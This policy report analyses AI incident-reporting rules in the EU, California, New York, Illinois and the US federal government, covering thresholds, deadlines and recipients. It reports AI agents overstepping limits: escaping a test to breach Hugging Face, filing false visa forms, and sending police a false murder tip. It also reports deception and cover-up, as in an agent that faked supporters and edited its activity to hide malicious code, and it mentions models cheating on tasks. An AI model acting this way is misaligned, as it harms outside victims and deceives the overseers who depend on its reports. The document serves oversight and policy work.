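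California has taken the narrow view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local). A spokesperson for the office added that the state did not intend the law to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". In the remarks quoted, neither explained which condition the breach had failed to meet. Snow spoke sixteen days before the METR and Redwood findings came out, so the best evidence of deception was not yet public.

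Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for strengthening the current law.

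According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the EU Code's item on serious cybersecurity breaches is a much better fit, and OpenAI notified EU authorities.

Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that, under the state definition, a developer must determine whether a model deceived it and whether the episode points to greater danger before it owes anyone a report, even though an investigation is supposed to establish both. The sequence of events supports them. The evidence on deception exists because OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders access, on terms that barred them from examining how well the company had responded.

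### The visa applications and the British tests

Anthropic's visa applications lacked the drama of the breach, which makes them a better test of where a threshold should lie. The model submitted one of the twenty applications in May and the other nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Nobody had told the model to use the real website, and even if Anthropic never explicitly put the live site off limits, the federal definition also covers implicit limits. The remaining doubt is whether the filings were "significant". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them in a group of cases with "minimal real-world impact" and ranks that group well below the company's earlier cybersecurity incidents. Hoefer thinks they closely resemble a control incident.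 That seems right, if only because a model that sends false paperwork to a government twenty times has a problem that should be investigated. The White House evidently took them seriously, since the disclosure prompted its demand for immediate reporting (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

None of this comes close to the state definition. There is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic, and an unfinished visa form has nothing to do with mass casualties. The EU Code would not require a report either, unless submitting a form counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which would be a strained reading. The one stray form in May was trivial, but noticing it and asking why it happened might have prevented the nineteen in August.

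The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent did something outside the bounds of the test to real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

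AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it thought models with alignment training would not need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope. The federal definition can still cover the episode, but only through the word "implicit", which also lets an operator decide afterwards what the limits had been.

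The state laws miss the episode for a different reason. The deception was directed at strangers, not at the model's developer. Those strangers were real people, and the deception was far more elaborate than anything in the visa case. Anthropic and OpenAI were not running the test, so they depended on AISI to learn what their models had done.

Several of the cases AISI describes were near misses in the everyday sense. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

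### A trial of escalation criteria

If the existing triggers miss events like these, what would a better set look like? Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote one and tried it on ten real cases. Their question was slightly different from a legislator's, namely which incidents need a response from more than one country. Each case passes through eight criteria in order:

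1. Did an AI system help to cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the case goes straight up, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
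5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a closely averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The outcome is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". For each case, the team asked which criterion it would have met, and on what evidence at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the answer changed.

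The criteria placed five cases under "escalate", two under "alert" and three under "discard". They worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool.

The criteria worked less well for harm that builds up in small amounts. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, where 4 is "severe". OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping such cases under the fourth criterion raised them over the severity threshold, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. These two findings seem to conflict. They conclude that severity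 scales suit deaths and financial losses but have no good way to add up distress, dependence and humiliation.

The near misses had mixed results. Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and within three minutes had obtained some 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but an attacker could have done a great deal, so the eighth criterion produced an alert. The case of an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. Requiring that confirmation is defensible for an international response but risky for near-miss reporting. Evidence about AI's role tends to be weakest early on, so a framework that tests for causation first may exclude a case before anyone considers whether it was a near miss.

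The exercise covered only ten cases, and the people who judged them also wrote the criteria. It tested the team's own framework, whereas the team's criticisms of the EU Act and California's law come from reading the texts. One of those criticisms is overstated. The team describes California's deception category as the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, but this overlooks the EU Code's item on cybersecurity breaches. The third criterion does suit the Hugging Face breach, which came three months later. If "loss of developer control" includes agents that leave a sealed test and attack another company, the case would have been escalated without anyone having to establish what the agents were hiding or from whom.

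### The case for making near-miss reports compulsory

GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. Gomez and colleagues cite precedents from industrial safety and banking, and from international aviation rules, under which authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame. They found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum preferred to leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

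The first argument for requiring reports of close calls is that they are much more common than catastrophes. AISI's agents overstepped in about one run in twelve, under conditions that encouraged it, and did no known harm. Arnold and Llerena add that if only mass casualties trigger a report, governments will mostly receive information they already have, because they would hear about fifty deaths anyway.

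But near misses could be so common that reports of them would overwhelm the authority. After finding four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search suggests that a company can reduce millions of flags to a handful of serious cases. It does not show how many near misses there were, since these are by definition less serious than those four, and the number could be enormous. Arnold and Llerena note that METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and an authority has no use for a separate report of each attempt.

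The volume of near misses seems to matter more for how developers should report them than for whether they should report them at all. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could report many near misses periodically, in aggregated and anonymised form, and keep rapid individual reports for the few that need an immediate response. Cybersecurity and banking regulators have dealt with excess reports, and their experience is a better guide to whether this works than any evidence yet available from AI.

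The frequency of near misses is useful only if they have the same causes as accidents. Otherwise, an authority could study thousands of them and still be surprised by an accident. The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence available on this question. Agents had been reaching the internet and passing messages since May, and they did the same things in July while working towards an attack on another company. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing of the systems around a task had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. Still, this is one case, reconstructed by people who knew how it ended, and nobody has published a count of similar signals that were not followed by harm. It is also not obvious that misbehaving test agents reveal much about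 quite different dangers, such as a user who patiently extracts help with a pathogen.

It is also difficult to write a definition that would have caught those signals in time. Whether an incident is "reasonably foreseeable" depends on who is judging. The staff who looked at the June alert saw nothing that justified stopping a test, and if the law had required them to judge whether a serious incident was foreseeable, they might well have said no. Lawyers could include or exclude almost any event, depending on how nervous or strict they were.

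A list of observable events would help more than a better adjective. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must report even a single case of smallpox, however mild, without first estimating whether it will spread. For AI, the list might include an agent that reaches the internet from an environment meant to have no access, uses credentials it was not given, or alters its own logs. Engineers can check whether each of these happened. A list will miss failures that nobody has thought of, which is a drawback when one aim is to discover new kinds, so a legislature would need to let the regulator revise it. Arnold and Llerena also call for that power.

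The last part of the argument is that near misses stay hidden unless the law requires developers to report them. An accident usually has a victim who can complain. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own network, the developer may be the only party that could know, and Gomez and colleagues point out that it has the least institutional incentive to report. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such containment failures, and that the others' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents as well. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local.

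Some near misses are hidden even from the developer, and a legal duty to report them could discourage developers from looking. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026. The company's first search missed it, and it surfaced in August only because staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, though no law required it to. If every incident it found had created a legal duty, and perhaps a liability, its lawyers might have preferred a smaller search. Arnold and Llerena describe the same incentive to look less carefully in risk assessments, when a duty to report arises only from what an assessment finds and nothing sets a minimum standard for the assessment.

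The voluntary system already has a version of this problem, because the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. Protecting companies that report honestly might reduce the problem, but it would not help with a company that never looks for near misses. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in much of its training, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses would probably need to set a minimum standard for such monitoring, so that a developer could not avoid the duty by switching its monitors off.

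## How long developers have, and when the clock starts

Monitoring also affects deadlines, because each EU and US state deadline starts when somebody, usually the developer, learns something about the incident, rather than when the incident happens. The developer then has between 24 hours and 15 days to report, depending on the law and the kind of harm.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | Clock starts when |
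|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
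| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | As above |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
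| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| Illinois | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| All three states | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |

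Some of these deadlines look odd. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a ruined power substation but ten to report a death. The EU's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in its older rules for medical devices. Article 73 also has a category the Code lacks, "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If an AI system wrongly refused benefits to people in several member states, its provider might have two days to report it under Article 73, and the developer of the underlying model fifteen under the Code.

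The EU's deadlines are maximums, and a report may be due sooner. Article 73 requires providers to report "immediately" once they have established that a causal link is reasonably likely, and signatories of the Code promise to report "without undue delay". The state laws have no such wording, so a developer in California may take the full 15 days even if it has all the facts it needs to report on the first day.

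The 24-hour rule applies to future danger, so a death that has already happened doesn't trigger it unless the model might hurt someone else. California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" this rule, so it is slightly unclear whether the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report. A cautious developer would file both, since the urgent notice may go to the police or another suitable agency.

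### What starts each clock

Under Article 73's general rule, in the European Union's *Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it "becomes aware of the serious incident". The rule for deaths is slightly stricter. The provider must report "as soon as it suspects" a causal relationship, and within ten days at most, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

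The better reading of Article 73 is that the outer limit starts once the provider knows that its system was part of a harmful event, even if it is still working out the cause. A slow investigation therefore gains the provider little time. A provider might object that it cannot be aware of a "serious incident" until it knows that its system led to the harm, because that link is part of the definition. But the outer limit would then be almost useless, since a provider that knows of a likely link already has to report immediately.

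"Where applicable", the clock can also start when the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident. A provider could therefore lose several days before its customer tells it about the incident.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the clock instead starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A developer could therefore know about a death for weeks before the clock starts, if it doesn't know that its model was involved. The duty to report also covers links that the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood", but the wording that starts the clock doesn't mention suspicion, and it is debatable whether a company can be aware of something it merely suspects. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, calls for reading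 the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. That favours starting the clock when the developer first suspects a link, though a company that wanted to delay could still claim it had thought the link was a coincidence.

Developers have the most room for delay in California, because its law doesn't say how sure they must be that an incident has occurred before the clock starts. They must report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", according to the copy of the statute on the legal research site Counsel Stack. Delay is even easier when a model deceives its developer, because deception counts as a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that takes three months to decide whether an episode meets that test could claim that the 15 days begin after that.

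New York and Illinois start the clock when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The test depends on the facts the company has, whatever it has concluded from them. If an engineer has read logs that plainly show a loss of control, the 72 hours are probably running, even if the company's lawyers are still debating how to classify the event. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes New York's wording as stricter than California's, which is mostly right. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also gives an alternative starting point, "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", and does not specify which of the two governs. A company might argue for the later one. A court would probably reject that argument, because the facts nearly always come before the determination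 and the reasonable-belief test would then be pointless. The Illinois General Assembly's text avoids this problem by omitting the determination.

Even under this wording, a company can delay the start of the clock by being slow to collect facts, for example by not checking its logs. None of these deadlines runs from when a developer *should* have known.

The rules also do not settle whose knowledge counts as the company's. Before the Hugging Face breach, different groups of OpenAI staff saw different warning signs between late May and early July. If those early events had been reportable, a lawyer could have argued for any of several starting dates. The White House's demand that developers disclose incidents "immediately" has the same gap, since it does not specify what starts the clock.

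### A death in March

Suppose a frontier developer supplies an AI agent that dispatches ambulances. On 1 March the agent overrides the human dispatchers, an ambulance arrives late, and a patient dies. On 10 March the developer's staff come across the death while reading logs and suspect that the agent contributed to it. On 20 March engineers confirm that it did.

Dispatching emergency services is a high-risk use under the AI Act. We assume that the agent's behaviour counts as a loss of control under the state laws, that the developer has signed the Code, and that all the rules are in force. The table counts calendar days, excluding the day the clock starts.

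| Rule | Latest report if suspicion starts the clock (10 March) | Latest report if the developer can wait for confirmation (20 March) |
|---|---|---|
| All three states, if further deaths are imminent | 11 March | 21 March |
| New York and Illinois | 13 March | 23 March |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 20 March | 20 March |
| EU Code of Practice | 20 March | 30 March |
| California | 25 March | 4 April |

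The dates in the middle column follow the more natural reading of each rule, although California's rule could almost as easily be read the other way. Article 73 has the same date in both columns because its outer limit does not depend on proof. Strictly, the provider should report well before 20 March, since it already suspects the agent on the 10th. If the ambulance service understood on 1 March what had happened, and its awareness counts, the deadline is 11 March, one day after the developer first hears of the death.

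Waiting for confirmation gives the developer ten more days under every rule except Article 73, nearly as much as the twelve-day difference between New York's deadline and California's. It can also make a report under a shorter deadline come later than one under a longer deadline. A developer that waits for confirmation in New York reports on 23 March, three days later than one that counts from suspicion under the Code, although the Code allows more than three times as long.

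Waiting would be hardest to defend under the 24-hour rule. If staff suspect on 10 March that an agent has overridden dispatchers, and the agent is still dispatching ambulances, they already have reason to fear another death.

Starting the clock at the death would remove the incentive to wait, but the New York report would be due on 4 March, six days before anyone at the developer knew about it.

### From first notice to final report

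The Code is the only one of these rules with a full timetable for staged reporting. The initial report, due at the deadlines in the first table, must cover seven items:

- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available material on the model's involvement;
- what the developer has done or intends to do in response;
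- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer supplies these to the best of its knowledge and records what it doesn't yet know. The root-cause analysis and any patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses, can come later. This removes much of the conflict between short deadlines and thorough reports, although an account of the chain of events written two days after a power failure may still contain a fair amount of guesswork.

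Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A comprehensive final report is due within 60 days of resolution. In the ambulance case, a developer that filed its initial report on 20 March would owe an update by 17 April. If it resolved the incident on 1 May, the final report would be due by 30 June, almost four months after the patient died.

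An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer therefore largely decides when the 60 days begin. It could delay the final report by keeping the incident open, but it would then have to submit an update every four weeks, including whatever it had learned about the root cause. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the developer may cover them in the reports on the first one, as long as it meets that incident's deadlines.

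Article 73 also lets a provider file an incomplete initial report and complete it later, but has no timetable for doing so.

California's reporting form has only four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model. New York's and Illinois's forms have the same four, though Illinois law requires developers to provide only the first three.

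Three of the items California requires would take a few minutes to fill in. Explaining why the incident qualifies is much harder because it requires a legal argument, whereas the Code mostly requires facts. A developer reporting deception in New York would have 72 hours to explain how the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Outside experts disagreed on that question for weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

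None of the three states requires a follow-up. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but if it doesn't, the authority may have only one paragraph written before anyone understood the incident.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the web page did not describe a suspect. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

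The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and told them that it had discovered the tip on 28 September. It published its own account on 9 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

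That complaint combines the 72 days Anthropic took to detect the tip with the nine more it took to notify the police, so detection accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total. Hoefer sees at least three clocks in the episode, and the reporting laws limit only one of them, the time between learning of an incident and reporting it. Even with a one-hour deadline, the police would not have heard until 28 September.

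People who encounter an incident can't be relied on to shorten the wait. The police had the tip from the start but had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it. Anthropic disclosed intrusions on 30 July that dated back as far as April, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything. Hugging Face may be the exception, because it caught its intruders before OpenAI did.

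A reporting deadline could have shortened the nine-day delay, but none applied because the tip went to a spam folder and harmed nobody. Nine days is three times New York's limit, but within California's fifteen days and the ten that the Code allows for a death. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the delay. It was investigating several kinds of unintended action at once, some of them on federal, state and local government websites, and it notified each agency and briefed the White House. Still, the police needed only a sentence telling them to ignore the tip. If a detective had received it, the police might have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist.

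Shortening the 72 days requires better monitoring. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The law does less to improve detection. The Code's recital on incident reporting justifies keeping track of relevant information beforehand on the grounds that it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of an incident. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. METR notes that the commitments in these frameworks are legally binding. This is the closest the state laws come to a duty to detect incidents, but developers write their own commitments and could promise very little.

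### Speed, accuracy and containment

An early report is likely to be incomplete, as Anthropic's July disclosure of its own intrusions was. The company had to check roughly 141,000 transcripts before the disclosure. It later explained that, because of the volume and its "desire to disclose incidents quickly", it relied on a search by AI agents, which missed the fourth incident.

The July explanation was also incomplete. Anthropic had attributed the internet access to the configuration of a test environment. The September analysis confirmed this but also identified two problems with the model itself. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. An authority that had closed its file in July might have concluded that configuring tests more carefully would fix the problem.

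Even so, waiting would probably have been worse, because it would have kept the affected organisations uninformed for another six weeks so that Anthropic could publish a more complete account. The July report was incomplete, but the three incidents in it were real. On 31 August, between the two accounts, Anthropic published an update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), while the in-depth analysis was still under way. In effect, the company was voluntarily reporting in stages, in public.

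A short deadline is much easier to justify when a follow-up report is compulsory. New York and Illinois set a short deadline but require no follow-up, so they will receive early reports containing mistakes that developers may never correct. California allows fifteen days, which gives developers more time to get the facts right, but authorities there may hear nothing until the emergency is over.

Reporting can also take engineers away from containing an incident, because those who best understand it are often the ones trying to stop it. This is a good argument against long forms in the first few days, but a colleague could write a brief notice from two or three facts. The Code's seven items are more of a burden, and its shortest deadline is for damaged infrastructure, when engineers are likely to be busiest. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", but the Code does not define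 that phrase. A continuing attack might well qualify, but if every emergency did, the two-day deadline would hardly ever apply.

Containing an incident can also be a reason to withhold details. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. That is a sensible reason to limit what is published, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling an authority that can keep the information secure.

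In some cases, a provider must report an incident early in order to contain it. Under Article 73's rule on preserving evidence, a provider that wanted to retrain the ambulance agent on 10 March would have to notify the authorities first, even if it was still unsure of the cause.

An incomplete notice can be useful because someone else may hold the missing information. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. The announcement probably helped, but would have come too late if Hugging Face had waited to identify the culprit.

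## Who receives the reports, and who else may see them

When a victim and a developer each know only some of the facts about an incident, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did, it helps if both reports reach someone who can match them. The reporting laws do little to ensure this, because they require reports to go to authorities with very different jobs, few of which have to share them with any of the others.

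| Recipient | What it receives | Its usual work | What it can do about a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Supervising general-purpose AI models | Demand information, test the model, seek changes or a fine |
| National market surveillance authorities (EU) | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Enforcing product rules | Order a fix, a withdrawal or a recall |
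| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Coordinating the response to disasters | Pass the report on; only the attorney general can sue |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, from January 2027 | Supervising banks and insurers | Write further rules; lawsuits fall to the attorney general |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Critical safety incidents, from January 2027 | Disaster response; enforcing state law | Pass the report on; sue |
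| Police or a public safety agency | Incidents that put lives in imminent danger (all three states) | Protecting people | Intervene on the spot |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary notices | Technical standards, intelligence, cyber defence | Advise companies and warn others |

The AI Office is the only one of these recipients whose main job is supervising AI models, and it has the strongest powers. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order changes, restrict a model's sale, or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Office judged OpenAI's notice about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation.

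Reports about high-risk systems go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, so if a hiring tool causes incidents in three countries, the reports go to three regulators. The type of regulator also depends on how the system is used. Financial supervisors generally oversee AI that banks use for lending, and data-protection authorities often oversee AI that the police use. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the national bodies that protect those rights.

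California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports through a confidential online portal on the web pages of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An emergency office with a cybersecurity centre seems well placed to handle an attack in progress, but it is less obviously equipped to decide whether a model's deception demonstrates increased catastrophic risk.

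*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, says that early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, so the office is gaining some expertise.

Cal OES receives the reports, but only the attorney general can seek penalties. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that false or misleading statements can also lead to penalties. The law lets both Cal OES and the attorney general forward incident reports, which implies that both can have them. This leaves little separation between the recipient and the enforcer, though such separation could make companies more candid.

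New York chose its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to receive reports. The department has no long record with AI models, but banks and insurers already have to notify it of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it is used to receiving reports on short deadlines and pursuing companies that file poor ones. Illinois names both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can sue, so lawyers are likely to read whatever a developer writes for emergency responders.

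For imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to work out which authority is appropriate. A city's police can clear a building but can't stop an agent running on a server in another state. A single contact point like the Coast Guard's National Response Center would solve this problem, but none of the three states has created one for AI.

### The federal channel

The White House would also like to receive reports, but so far it has relied on agreements with companies. On 29 September it announced an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

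Ten days later, on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". As Curi and colleagues point out, the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It also did not define "incident" or name an office to receive the reports. Its only stated basis was the task force's own role and a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading companies.

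That memorandum appears to be the September accord, which President Trump has called "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that ignored the October demand would therefore break no reporting law, but it might face other consequences. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Losing foreign customers could cost a developer far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. But the threat is a poor substitute for a deadline, because a company cannot tell in advance how late a report must be to provoke such a response.

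The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It put Michael in charge of building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) and other problems. Michael will have to decide which jailbreaks matter, because users produce them constantly and most are harmless. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but the charter started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

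The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA followed a day later. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that it creates channels for telling the three agencies about near misses as well as control incidents, so it invites far more reporting than any of the state laws require.

In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarised a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. Its list of future work included sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. It is therefore unclear who should send even a voluntary notice when one company built the model and another was running it.

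Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with companies in mid-November, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of Emergent, a software company. At the same meeting, the task force, which had threatened companies a month earlier, urged agencies to limit the liability of those that report. On 3 December the White House published dated commitments from the six companies in the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised internal safety teams, outside auditors and a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year, with minimum standards and, if possible, board reviews to follow in January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, none of which is a deadline for reporting incidents.

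Another federal channel would collect reports from victims. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to tell CISA about serious cyber incidents. The detailed rule was still pending in late September, and important points were uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Once the rule applies, a hospital hacked by an AI agent might have to report the attack even if the agent's developer does not.

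In November, CISA revised its incident form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts notice attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). This could help if an agent attacked several companies in one night, since each company might think it was the only victim.

### Victims, competitors and the public

None of the AI reporting laws requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by the developer's model. The federal guidance recommends notification, and privacy laws may require it if personal data leaked. Otherwise, the developer decides whether to notify the organisation.

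OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then wrote to an inbox for general public enquiries. It later apologised and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

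A report to a regulator would not have helped the Australian government unless the regulator passed it on, which the state laws don't require. A victim also needs to know sooner than a regulator does, because the victim may have to change passwords or check what the intruder altered. A duty to notify victims would add little work, since the developer usually knows whose system its model entered. The federal guidance also recommends giving outsiders a way to tell a developer that its agent is causing trouble.

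Other developers may also need a warning. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw that could have affected anyone using the same software. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They argue that the examination of the Hugging Face breach benefited from being public, because many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI's competitors.

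So far the public has depended largely on what companies choose to publish. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents alongside it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). This is more than most developers have offered, but OpenAI wrote the criteria and can change them.

### Confidentiality and onward sharing

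The California Legislature described "public-facing information sharing" as a key instrument in the law's opening findings, but it exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot demand them. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. Aggregation will not hide anything if only one incident occurs in a year. Very few companies train models above the law's computing threshold, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may also let readers guess which company it describes.

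Officials can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. The list doesn't mention foreign regulators, other developers or victims. It also doesn't clearly cover New York's regulator, since "state agencies" most naturally means California's own. The exemption from disclosure is a matter of California law, so if Cal OES forwarded a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern that copy. The company would then have to rely on that act's general protection for confidential business information.

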